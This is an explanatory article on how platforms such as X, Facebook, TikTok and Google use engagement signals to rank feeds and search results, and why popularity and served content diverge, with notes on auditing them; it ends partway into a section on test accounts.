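# How user engagement relates to what recommender and search systems show

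## What engagement signals are and how ranking systems use them

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommender systems produce the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) and the home pages of YouTube and TikTok. A search engine does a related job, but the person types a query first. Both learn from what people do with the items they are shown, such as liking a post, watching a video to the end, or clicking a link. This behaviour is usually called engagement, and an engagement signal is one recorded action that a system can learn from.

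Served content means the items that a system places in someone's feed or search results, whether or not the person reacts to them. When the posts with the most likes and comments do not fill most of a platform's feed, critics have cited this gap between popularity and served content as evidence that the platform tilts its feed for political ends. Whether the gap is evidence of anything depends on which actions the system records and what it computes from them.

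### What platforms record

Explicit signals are actions that a person takes on purpose in response to an item or its author, such as liking, commenting, sharing or following. Implicit signals are behaviour that the person did not intend as feedback, such as the seconds spent on a video, a pause while scrolling, a quick skip or a click. Negative signals count against an item, and include hiding a post, blocking its author and reporting it to moderators. A signal can be both implicit and negative. For example, when someone opens a web search result and returns to the list three seconds later, the quick return counts against that page, even though the person did not mean to rate it.

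Some explicit signals exist only to steer the feed. Meta, for example, puts "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on posts. Pressing "Show more" temporarily raises the ranking scores of that post and similar ones, and pressing "Show less" lowers them. A ranking score is the number a system uses to order the available items for one person at one moment.

Outsiders see only a small part of this record. They can read the public totals of likes, comments, shares and views under a post. The platform's own logs also include skips, viewing time, hides and reports, and they link each action to a person and to an exposure (one instance of an item being shown to someone). Without exposures, a total of likes is hard to interpret. Suppose one post gets 10,000 likes from 2 million exposures and another gets 300 from 5,000. The first has more likes, but its engagement rate (engagement divided by exposures)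 is 0.5%, compared with 6% for the second. If a platform shows view counts, outsiders can roughly estimate this rate, but they can't tell which people saw the post or who scrolled past it in annoyance.

### How X puts a feed together

X has published an unusually detailed description of a working feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised on 10 January 2026 to release the code within a week and again every four weeks, and PPC Land (2026) reported the release on 20 January. Musk's AI company, xAI, keeps the code in a repository named x-algorithm on the software-sharing site GitHub. An update on 15 May added a small trained model so that anyone can run the whole process on their own machine. X (2026) describes the sequence of steps in its notes to that version.

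When a reader opens the app, the system loads the reader's recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers a pool of candidate posts to choose from. Some are recent posts by accounts the reader follows. The rest come from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and a model named Phoenix is used to find them. Phoenix turns the reader's history into a long list of numbers and each post into another list of the same length. The system compares the two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The posts with the largest totals enter the pool.

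Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the reader's own posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts from authors or with keywords that the reader has blocked or muted. The remaining posts go to a second part of Phoenix, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. For each post, it estimates how likely this reader is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on, and a sum combines those estimates into one score. When the model evaluates a post, it can use the reader's history but not the other candidates, so Phoenix gives the post the same estimates regardless of which other posts are candidates.

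Several adjustments follow the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the much larger body of code that X released in August 2026, gives the numbers:

- Posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow.
- An author's first post in the ranking keeps its whole score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The figures fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k, where k is the number of that author's posts already placed higher.
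- One post with few views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can rise to about the 15th or 16th place, which gives it a chance of being seen at all.
- A last reshuffle trades some score for variety among the top posts.

According to the same source, the ranking selects 50 posts from a few thousand, and 35 reach the reader. The extra 15 allow for a later check that removes deleted posts, spam, violent material and anything else X's visibility rules exclude. The software adds advertisements last and may move ordinary posts so that no advertisement appears beside unsuitable material. For three minutes after a request, a refresh can reuse the same scored pool, so anyone who records feeds should not count two quick refreshes as independent observations.

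### The score

The sum at the centre of this process is short. For one reader and one post,

S = Σ w(a) × P(a)

where *a* runs over the possible actions, w(a) is a weight that X chooses for the action, and P(a) is the estimated probability that this reader will take it on this post. Likes, replies and shares carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.

As an example with invented weights, suppose the formula counts a like as 1, a reply as 10 and a hide as −20. Post A already has 50,000 likes and post B has 400.

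| Action | Weight | Probability for post A | Contribution | Probability for post B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Hide | −20 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Score | | | −0.13 | | 0.12 |

Post B ranks first, although post A has 125 times as many likes and this reader is slightly more likely to like it. The one-in-a-hundred chance that the reader hides post A lowers its score enough to put it second. A formula that used only the like probabilities would have reversed the order. The order can also change with the reader. For someone whose probabilities for post A are 0.15, 0.003 and 0.001, it scores 0.15 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.16, and it ranks first if post B stays at 0.12 for that person. Each reader gets a separate order that changes with each request, so an outsider has no single platform-wide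 order to compare with a ranking by likes.

The calculation does not use the figures 50,000 and 400. Public counts still matter, because the model learned its probabilities from other people's reactions, and the May code includes a component that fetches engagement counts for each candidate. Totals can also decide whether a post gets into the pool. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a post's first like and its 32nd each open one more route to strangers. So a post with many likes has had more chances to be a candidate and may have higher predictions, but its total does not guarantee it a place.

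In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, these weights apply to the chance that a particular reader will like or report the post, not to the number of likes and reports it has received. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes confuses the two. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report takes 0.0234 off the score, and a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025, so the two nearly cancel. Reports that people actually file may still hurt a post through moderation or later training of the model.

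### How many actions, and which weights

In its May notes, X lists fifteen predicted actions. Eleven are favourable to a post, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video and dwelling (lingering on a post). The other four, "not interested", block, mute and report, are unfavourable. People who read the code counted more. codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* counts 18 probabilities and one continuous measure. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the May release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the August figure at about sixty, and Mick, writing in early December, refers to 31 scores. Some of the spread reflects real changes, so a count means little without a release date. Some probably reflects different ways of counting, since the code contains predictions with a weight of zero.

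X's January release included the architecture but withheld the weights, as VentureBeat noted at the time. The notes to the May release give the formula without numbers. X did not publish the weights it was using until 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like") (Antipov, 2026). TechCrunch's report, reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, also says that this release included the parameters for weighting the signals. X has since changed several of the weights.

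Many of the multipliers in circulation are much older and come from code that Twitter published in spring 2023, for a system that X has since replaced. In January 2026, when no current weights were public, PiunikaWeb (2026) presented the 2023 numbers as findings from the new code and said that a reply which the author answers equals about 150 likes. Accounts of the 2023 weights also differ. NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, repeated an interpretation in which a reply was worth 27 reposts, while PostEverywhere, a vendor of posting software, published a table from the April 2023 documentation that puts it at 13.5 reposts. The next table compares that documentation with the August 2026 values, which come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and, for "not interested", from Mick.

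| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 on an original post if reader and author follow each other |
| Copying the post's link | not in the formula | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for negative feedback in general | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A comparison of served content with likes on X relies on one of the most lightly weighted favourable actions. Copied links and reports have some of the heaviest weights but appear in no public count. Likes can still matter despite their low weight, because they are far more common than copied links and the score adds up each action's weight times its probability.

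Implicit signals have become more prominent since 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which studies free expression at Columbia University, was glad that the older formula did not appear to predict whether a reader would pause on a post, arguing that such predictions promote material people stare at but don't endorse. The 2026 code does predict dwell time. In the August version, each expected second adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Musk said that X was building models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The counts under a post don't show viewing time, so they explain less of the ranking as a feed relies more on it.

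X's published code is good evidence of the form of the calculation, but weaker evidence of what any given person sees. The formula is the same in every reading of the 2026 releases, and Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, has said that people outside the company can run the ranker. But nobody outside X can confirm that its servers run this code with these settings, as readers on Slashdot pointed out within days of the August release. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, had already doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, its comment on the January release, that a partial publication would settle the accusations of favouritism against X, partly because the role of the Grok model in the ranking remained unclear. The formula also multiplies each weight by a probability, and the probabilities for a real reader depend on logs that X has not released.

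The formula combines probabilities learned from users' behaviour, such as the chance that a user will reply to a post, with weights chosen by X's employees. X says in its notes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and that the transformer learns relevance from people's behaviour, but this describes only the probabilities. Employees decided that a reply is worth ten likes, and they also set the 75% figure for strangers' posts and the penalty for repeated authors.

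### Clicks in web search

A search engine starts from a query and looks in its index for web pages that fit the query's words and apparent meaning. It then uses engagement to help rank those pages. A football site with millions of daily visitors does not come up for "renew passport" because it doesn't fit the query. But if people who search for "renew passport" tend to open the second result and stay there, while those who open the first come straight back, that is a reason to swap the two results.

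The best public evidence of how Google uses engagement signals comes from the antitrust case the US government and a group of states brought against the company. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies describes data that pair a query with the user's reaction to the results. In the passages Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes, the court's examples are the link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over it, and whether and how quickly the user returns from the page. The court calls these data the raw material Google uses to improve its search services. It also describes Navboost, a ranking system that Google trains on 13 months of such data.

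The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) selects evidence to support the plaintiffs' case, but it quotes sworn testimony and Google's internal papers. According to one of those papers, quoted in the part reposted as *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, Google observes how people react to documents "to work around our inability to understand documents", and the reaction it uses most in web ranking is the click. In another part, reposted as *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, a Microsoft witness, Parakhin, explains that once people have issued a query and either read certain results or clicked straight back from them, the engine has a good deal of information about which results are good and can simply memorise them.

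A court has examined witnesses and internal documents on what Google's systems actually use, which nobody has done for X's feed. But unlike the evidence from X, the court's opinion contains no table of weights, so nobody could use it to calculate how many clicks move a page up by one place. The ruling also doesn't make Google's logs public. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that Google must make certain click-and-query data available to "Qualified Competitors", meaning rival search companies.

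A test of search results should compare the engagement that items get after the same query. A page's overall popularity or a video's total likes also include reactions from people who were looking for something else or weren't looking for anything. An item with few likes can rank first because it is more relevant to the query, and auditors who don't account for relevance will mistake this for favouritism.

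### What it would take for a feed to reflect its users

Defenders of these systems often say that a feed merely reflects its users, that it gives them more of what they respond to, and that any slant in it comes from them. These are three separate claims, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

One claim is that the ranking follows the signals. If so, the content a person is shown should change when their reactions change, and little else should affect it. X's formula makes this partly plausible because its probabilities come from behaviour. But the company's weights, discounts and filters also affect the feed, and a platform could change them without any change in its users. Researchers can test the claim from outside by giving otherwise identical accounts different habits and recording what each account is shown, or by comparing the order of results with the engagement they attract.

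Engagement signals are also partly a product of the ranking itself. People can only react to posts they are shown, and an item at the top of a list gets clicks partly because of its position. The system then learns from those clicks. X occasionally lifts a little-seen post to about the 15th place to address this problem, since a post with no exposure gets no reactions to base an estimate on. A ranking could follow the signals perfectly and still be repeating its own earlier choices. Measuring how much this happens requires changing the ranking for a random group of people and seeing how their engagement shifts, which is far easier for a platform than for an outsider.

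The remaining statement, that the signals express what people want, is in doubt. A like may be a fair sign of approval, but people also slow down for car crashes and reply to posts that infuriate them. In a post quoted by 404 Media (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to their seeing ragebait. Checking whether the signals express what people want requires comparing them with stated preference, which is what people say they want to see when asked. More data on clicks and viewing time can't replace asking, because those data record the same behaviour whose meaning is in doubt.

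The defence needs all three statements to be true, so evidence against any one of them defeats it, but that evidence does not establish political manipulation. If supporters of one party hide posts they dislike more readily than supporters of the other, a negative weight on hiding that is the same for everyone would remove more opposing posts from the first group's feeds. A researcher who counted posts by party would then find an imbalance that nobody at the company had chosen. Conversely, an employee who wanted to help one side could pick weights that look neutral in the code but favour the way that side's supporters behave. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about why the company chose its weights, as well as measurements of what the feed contains.

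## Reasons why engagement and served content come apart

Political favouritism is only one of at least nine reasons why the posts with the most likes may not be the ones that appear most in people's feeds. Before recording any feeds, an investigator should list all nine, with the trace each would leave and the data that would show it. Some of those data are available only briefly. For example, a post's view count when it appears in someone's feed will have changed an hour later, and nobody can work out the earlier count from later totals.

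### Exposure and supply

A video's total likes grow as more people see it. A system that ranks by the chance of a like will therefore favour a video with 900 likes from 10,000 views (9%) over one with 10,000 likes from 1,000,000 views (1%). Anyone who looks only at totals will think the system is promoting the less popular video. Meta lists the ratio of clicks, likes and comments to views among the inputs to Facebook's ranking.

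If exposure explains a gap in likes, dividing likes by views makes most of the gap disappear. But this works only if the view counts are reliable. During an outage in January 2026, some TikTok creators saw zero views on videos that people had watched, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). Small samples are also a problem, because one very widely viewed post can dominate an average over dozens of posts. In Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, the reported views of Musk's posts in February 2023 range from under 8 million to 118.4 million.

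The supply of posts also limits what a feed can show. Suppose 2% of new videos are about a border dispute, and people who see them like them far more than other videos. The subject may have the highest average likes on the platform and still make up only a few percent of what feeds show, because the system soon runs out of unseen videos about it. In that case, the subject's share of feeds should roughly follow its share of the candidate pool, which outsiders can rarely count. Facebook has two such pools to count, because a lightweight model cuts the eligible posts to about 500 before the full ranking, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

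Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) made a partial count of supply in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. They classed a channel as aligned with a party if at least 75% of its videos supported that party or attacked the other, and found 56 Democratic-aligned and 75 Republican-aligned channels. Among the top 50 on each side, the Republican channels had more followers and likes at the median but had published fewer videos, so which side supplied more depends on whether one counts channels or videos. The researchers found these channels in their own dataset, which consists largely of videos that TikTok had served to their test accounts (automated accounts that imitate users), so TikTok's ranking may have shaped their estimate of supply. A sample of videos collected without using the feed would avoid this problem.

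### Signals that outsiders cannot see

Facebook predicts how likely someone is to scroll past a post. Meta's list of inputs includes how many seconds the person spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how often they quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past week. A post with a high rate of likes per view can still rank lower because many of the other viewers scroll past it immediately.

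Dividing engagement by views doesn't remove a gap with this cause, which should also appear on nonpolitical subjects. Confirming the cause requires the platform's logs or viewing histories that volunteers export from their own accounts. Adjusting for public counts isn't enough. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the partisan difference in TikTok's recommendations persisted after they accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. This is evidence against explanations based on those five figures, but it doesn't rule out that, for example, viewers of Democratic videos skipped more of them, because the researchers had no data on skips.

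Engagement and served content can also diverge when a ranking formula leaves out a signal. PPC Land noted that X's January 2026 code predicted 19 kinds of action but not clicks on outside links. It argued that this reduces the reach of posts with links because people who follow a link often leave X, so the model learns to predict little further engagement from such posts. The article also cites an October 2024 test in which Jesse Colombo's posts with links got 94% fewer views than identical posts without them. That test came before the 2026 system, so it is better evidence that links reduce views than of why they do. If PPC Land's argument is right, news organisations would lose reach on X even without a rule about news.

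### How Facebook changed the value of a reaction

Facebook's emoji reactions show how much a company can change its ranking weights in a few years. Facebook added five reactions to the like button in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used internal documents to trace how the ranking formula weighted them. The table gives the weights as multiples of the weight of a like.

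| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other, and its staff reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and so signalled a stronger impression. Publicly, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Other weights were higher still. A reply could count up to 30 times as much as a like, and the weight for live video, which Facebook was trying to promote, could reach 600.

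In 2017, Facebook gave all five reactions the same extra weight, without intending to promote angry material. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline's emphasis on anger for this reason. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff then knew that the weight promoted angry material, but the company kept it at four until the following year. At the last minute, managers stopped one proposal to lower it worldwide.

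It was unclear from the start what an "angry" reaction on Facebook meant. Mark Zuckerberg once told a user that people could press "angry" to show they disliked something, although doing so made Facebook show more of it. In April 2019 the company added a way to demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions, so the same click could raise a post's score in one part of the system and lower it in another. The documents don't show how widely Facebook used this demotion. When Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active as before.

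In its current description of the feed, Meta says that it uses predictions of an angry reaction to reduce a post's distribution. In 2017, a post likely to provoke thousands of angry reactions would have had a large advantage. Testing Facebook with old data therefore requires the weights that applied at the time, which Facebook doesn't publish.

### Search, personal prediction and new items

Search results often depend on an item's age as well as on the query. For posts in Facebook's search results, the inputs in Meta's *Facebook Search AI system* include the number of likes, the click-through rate (how often people who see a result click it), the post's language and age, and a prediction of whether the searcher wants news. On the day of an earthquake, an hour-old report with 12 likes may rank above last year's post with 40,000 because it is newer. Such gaps between engagement and ranking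 should be widest for news queries and should shrink when the investigator compares posts of similar age that fit the query equally well. The investigator needs to save the exact query and the times of the search and of each post. Repeating the search in Facebook's Feeds tab, where results aren't personalised, also helps separate the effect of the query from that of the account's history.

Recommender systems predict what each person will engage with, so platform-wide popularity doesn't determine what any one person sees. Suppose 5% of a million users love wrestling. A wrestling video shown to those 50,000 people gets 20,000 likes, and a gardening video shown to 400,000 people gets 12,000. The wrestling video has more likes, but 95% of users may never see it. A researcher who records the feeds of typical users will find far less wrestling than the total likes suggest. This gap should vary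 sharply from person to person, and for wrestling fans it should shrink or reverse. Testing this requires feeds from many accounts with known histories. The signals that matter also differ between people. Meta gives the example of someone who never presses "like", for whom time spent reading may be a better signal.

Systems also show new items to find out whether anyone wants them. X, for example, occasionally boosts a post that few people have seen. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* is less specific, saying that the company creates opportunities for the "discovery of new things" that a person might like. Posts shown as trials should be recent, have few views, and come from many accounts on many subjects, and most should soon stop appearing. If the little-seen posts keep coming from one political side, trials are a poor explanation unless that side also posts more new material.

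To recognise a trial, the investigator has to record an item's engagement counts when it appears and check them again later. Looking them up only a week afterwards is misleading, because by then the successful trials have become popular posts and the failed ones look like unpopular posts that the platform pushed for no reason.

### Demotion, safety rules and fake engagement

Platforms rank some posts lower without removing them. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, how far Facebook demotes a post may depend on how often its author has broken the rules and on the system's confidence in its judgement. Meta may also change its enforcement temporarily in one region or during "a critical event", and it demotes some borderline material, such as profanity or gory images, only for people who prefer not to see it. So two posts with the same engagement rate can reach very different numbers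 of people, depending on the author, the date and the viewer.

Dated records of rule changes are the main evidence that rules, as well as user behaviour, affect what people see. According to Meta's log of changes, *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company stopped using its list of broadly untrusted news publishers as a ranking signal in March 2023 and removed fourteen more guidelines in July 2025. A study that ran through that July would have covered two sets of rules, so a shift in what people saw might have had nothing to do with their behaviour. An abrupt change across a whole category of posts, on or near a recorded date, suggests that a rule change caused it.

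A platform's written rule may have little effect on what its feed shows. According to Merrill and Oremus, a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. One form of demotion halved a post's score, so a post with a billion points still had half a billion and stayed at the top of the feed.

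A platform may apply different safety rules to different accounts. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes a confidential company document that Bloomberg had obtained. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of users. A researcher who compares only two test accounts may therefore be comparing accounts from different groups. Running many accounts with the same habits shows how much feeds vary for other reasons.

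A platform may discount engagement it considers fake. If it ignores likes it attributes to bots but leaves them in the public total, a post may have 50,000 likes and almost no reach, and its author may believe the company is suppressing it. Facebook used to count a comment of "yes" or a single full stop as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. In 2020 it stopped counting single-character comments, though people reading the thread would still see them. Signs of fake engagement, including during elections, include likes that arrive in bursts or come from new, nearly empty accounts. Investigators can check for these signs using a list of the accounts that reacted and when they did so. The demotions Meta removed in July 2025 included those for inauthentic sharing and "suspicious virality", and Meta gives no reason in the log for removing them.

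### Boosts and suppression by owners

Companies have also chosen by hand which content to promote. Forbes reported in January 2023 that staff at TikTok and its parent company ByteDance picked videos and pushed them into feeds until they reached a set number of views, a practice they called "heating". The report relied on six current and former employees and on internal documents. According to one document, heated videos made up 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok replied that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in US feeds. Both figures could be right, since one is a share of views and the other a share of videos. If they covered the same feeds, a promoted video would have had roughly 500 to 1,000 times the views of an average one.

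Staff used heating to win over influencers and brands, and some heated their own accounts or those of people close to them. One account gained more than three million views this way. TikTok didn't label heated videos in feeds, so outsiders couldn't tell them from ordinary hits. The *Forbes* report is good evidence that the tool existed and that employees had wide discretion in using it, but it doesn't establish that they used it for political purposes. TikTok declined to say whether staff in China had ever heated videos or whether anyone had heated material from the Chinese government.

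The best-documented boost for one person happened at Twitter in February 2023. On the night of the Super Bowl, a post by President Biden got nearly 29 million impressions (Twitter's count of exposures), while one by Musk got about 9.1 million. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported from interviews and internal documents that about 80 people then worked on the problem. One possible cause they considered was that many users had blocked or muted Musk. Another was falling interest in him, which an engineer had already suggested to Musk, who then fired the engineer. A technical fault was also possible, because some internal estimates showed his posts appearing only half as often as they should. By Monday afternoon, the team had exempted his posts from the usual filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000.

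*Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. He said that his likes and views over six months showed no boost, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. The reporters stood by their story. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes an outside check by Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology, who collected Musk's figures through Twitter's data service. Musk's impressions rose by 737% in the hours of the reported change, and his daily impressions almost tripled.

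Graham's figures show when Musk's exposure jumped, but they can't show why, because the bug Musk described would also have raised his impressions. The case for a deliberate boost is based on the documents and interviews, and the measurements are consistent with it.

A later study shows how hard it is to explain a change in engagement without evidence from inside the platform. Graham and Andrejevic examined engagement on X during the 2024 US election. Their abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, reports a sudden shift around mid-July for all the accounts they studied, which they took as a sign of changes to the platform. The shift coincided with Musk's endorsement of Donald Trump on 13 July. But Musk posted it shortly after an assassination attempt on Trump, which would also have drawn people to political posts, so the date alone can't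 show whether the shift came from a new ranking or a surge of interest.

Written instructions are stronger evidence of suppression. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that in 2019 the *Guardian* reported on leaked TikTok moderation guidelines, which suggest that the company censored subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. According to Forbes, TikTok has acknowledged that it used to censor content critical of China. The guidelines are evidence of what TikTok told its moderators at the time, but they don't show how consistently moderators obeyed, whether the Chinese state had asked for the rules, or whether similar rules applied later. Researchers have since tried to answer the last question by comparing China-related searches with likes.

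In 2021 Meta began openly reducing political content in Facebook's feed, saying that users had asked for less. In January 2025 it announced that it would bring political posts back and rank them more like other posts. An audit in 2023 could have found that political posts reached fewer people than expected from their likes, and this public policy might have been the cause. Meta's announcements establish the policy and its dates, but not how large the reduction was or whether one party's supporters lost more reach than the other's. Meta says it continues to "test and refine" its treatment of political content.

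### What a gap or a match can prove

TikTok's US business changed owners in January 2026, and within days users complained that it was suppressing posts critical of President Trump or about the immigration agency ICE. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether the company was censoring content critical of Trump, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* (2026). TikTok blamed a power outage. Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven co-authors found that activity on all the topics they tracked fell almost to zero around the outage and then began to recover, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

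A fall across every topic fits a technical failure much better than political censorship, and the researchers found no support in the public data for systematic censorship. They could not rule out that a small number of posts were removed or hidden, because this would not show in the overall trend. They also could not study reports that TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein" in private messages, because they had no access to those messages. Users had seen a real drop in views, but an outage, censorship or both could have caused it.

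A match between likes and served content isn't reliable evidence of neutrality either. Suppose two topics have 100 posts each, and viewers like 5% of the posts they see on either topic. The platform's owner then orders that topic B get a tenth of topic A's exposure. Topic A's posts collect 50,000 likes from 1,000,000 exposures, and topic B's collect 5,000 from 100,000. Topic A now has ten times as much exposure and ten times as many likes per post, so an auditor would find that the two ratios match, even though the owner's order caused both. Heating can go unnoticed in the same way, because a video that staff push to three million views will usually gather likes from those views.

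Engagement rates don't reveal the owner's order either, since they are 5% for both topics. But they give the investigator a better question to ask, which is why two equally well-liked topics got such different exposure. A smaller interested audience could explain the difference even if the owner gave no order, so the investigator still has to check the other possible causes.

| Cause | Mechanism | Trace | Data that would reveal it |
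|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | More views bring more likes | The gap shrinks when likes are divided by views | Reliable view counts |
| Supply | Few items of a kind exist | Share of feeds follows share of the candidate pool | A count of items made without using the feed |
| Hidden signals and weights | Skips, viewing time or hides outweigh likes | The gap survives division by views and affects non-political subjects | Platform logs, exported viewing histories, weights for the right dates |
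| Query match and recency | Search favours relevant or new items | The gap shrinks among equally relevant items of similar age | Exact queries, search times, posting times |
| Personal prediction | Each person gets a different ranking | The gap varies with the account's history | Feeds from many accounts with known habits |
| Trial showings | The system tests new items | Young, little-seen items appear briefly across many subjects | Counts at first appearance and again later |
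| Demotion and safety rules | Rules lower items without removing them | Reach changes by category, author, region or date | Dated rules, many identical test accounts |
| Discounted fake engagement | The system ignores likes that still appear in public | High totals, little reach, bursts of likes from empty accounts | Identities of reacting accounts and times of reactions |
| Boosts or suppression by owners | Staff override the ranking, on their own initiative or under state pressure | A sudden change for one account or topic, or no visible trace | Internal documents, testimony, exposure records from before and after |

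## Recording what was served and what people engaged with

Comparing what a platform shows with what people like requires a record of each. Served content is much harder to record, so journalists and researchers have often used the most popular posts as a rough picture of what people see. A 2021 dispute about Facebook illustrates how this goes wrong.

### Most engaged and most viewed on Facebook

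In July 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, began publishing a daily list of the ten link posts from US Facebook pages that got the most engagement. The figures came from CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned. Zuckerman (2021) observed in *What content is popular on Facebook?* that on most days the top posts came from right-wing commentators and outlets. In the list for 13 July 2021, which Nieman Lab reprinted, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro had four of the ten places. Other days were more mixed. In the list for 18 August, which Social Media Today reprinted, Shapiro and Love Meow, a site about cats, had two places each.

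That August Facebook published its own list of what Americans had seen in their feeds between April and June. IDDP's *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing* reports that the most-viewed link, with 87.2 million views, led to an obscure site that charges people to spend time with former Green Bay Packers football players. Engadget reported that Facebook's lists did not include Shapiro, Fox News, Newsmax or Dan Bongino, all regulars near the top of the engagement lists.

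Facebook argued that engagement is a poor guide to reach, meaning the number of people who see a post. Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) reported that 57% of the posts people saw came from friends and family. Posts with links made up less than 13% of views, and the top news domains accounted for 0.31% of all views. If those figures are right, Roose's lists of link posts came from a small part of what people saw in the feed.

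Critics thought Facebook had picked the measure that suited it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook transparency report turns out to be anything but* treated the report as a coordinated reply to Roose. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook’s Most Popular Content* (2021) objected that the second report, published that November, ranked items by viewers and counted each person once, however often that person saw the item. A site that 10 million people see once would therefore outrank a site that 5 million people see forty times, although the second has 200 million views and the first has 10 million. Facebook also left out some links, including shortened links and links that did not produce a preview, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* guide.

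Both sides' lists could be accurate. Roose ranked single posts over one day, while Facebook ranked links, domains, pages and posts over three months, so a link that thousands of people shared separately could top Facebook's list without any one post making Roose's. Neither list represents an ordinary feed. Facebook's second report acknowledged that the most-viewed posts made up only a small fraction of all views, so political posts could have filled a good part of people's feeds without any single one reaching the top 20. Outsiders needed views and engagement for the same posts to settle the argument, but CrowdTangle did not supply view counts, as Edelson (2024) pointed out in *Getting to know the TikTok Research API*.

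### Working with the platform

The platform's own logs are the most direct evidence of exposure. Appel, Kim and colleagues used them to study 49 networks of accounts that hid who ran them (*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). Their study was part of a joint project between Meta and outside researchers. Between late June 2020 and mid-February 2021, at least 36.8 million US adults on Facebook saw something from these networks, about 15% of the platform's active adult users. On Instagram the figure was 3 million, or about 2%. These figures exclude people who saw only the networks' ads.

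This material had twelve times as many viewers on Facebook as on Instagram but only two and a half times as many views (175 million against 70 million), because Instagram viewers saw it far more often on average. A count of viewers alone would not show how often each person saw it, a complaint The Markup had made about Facebook's lists.

Earlier studies of such networks mostly had to infer exposure from proxies, such as who followed or mentioned the accounts. Counting followers here would have missed much of the audience. Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, and their reach on Facebook came largely from ordinary users resharing their posts. People who saw a reshared post may never have followed the account that first posted it.

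Material can also reach many people while making up a small share of what each person sees. Among study participants who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of their views of political content on Facebook.

Collaborating with companies has limits too. Meta identified the networks and decided which accounts belonged to them, so the data exclude any network it did not detect, as well as some whose data it had not kept. The researchers worked with aggregated figures. A company can also refuse to collaborate, and has an obvious reason to do so if it is favouring a political side.

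### Test accounts

Researchers need no permission to use a test account, and they can record every item it is served, the item's position, and the public counts at that moment. They also control the account's history, which they can't do with real people's accounts.

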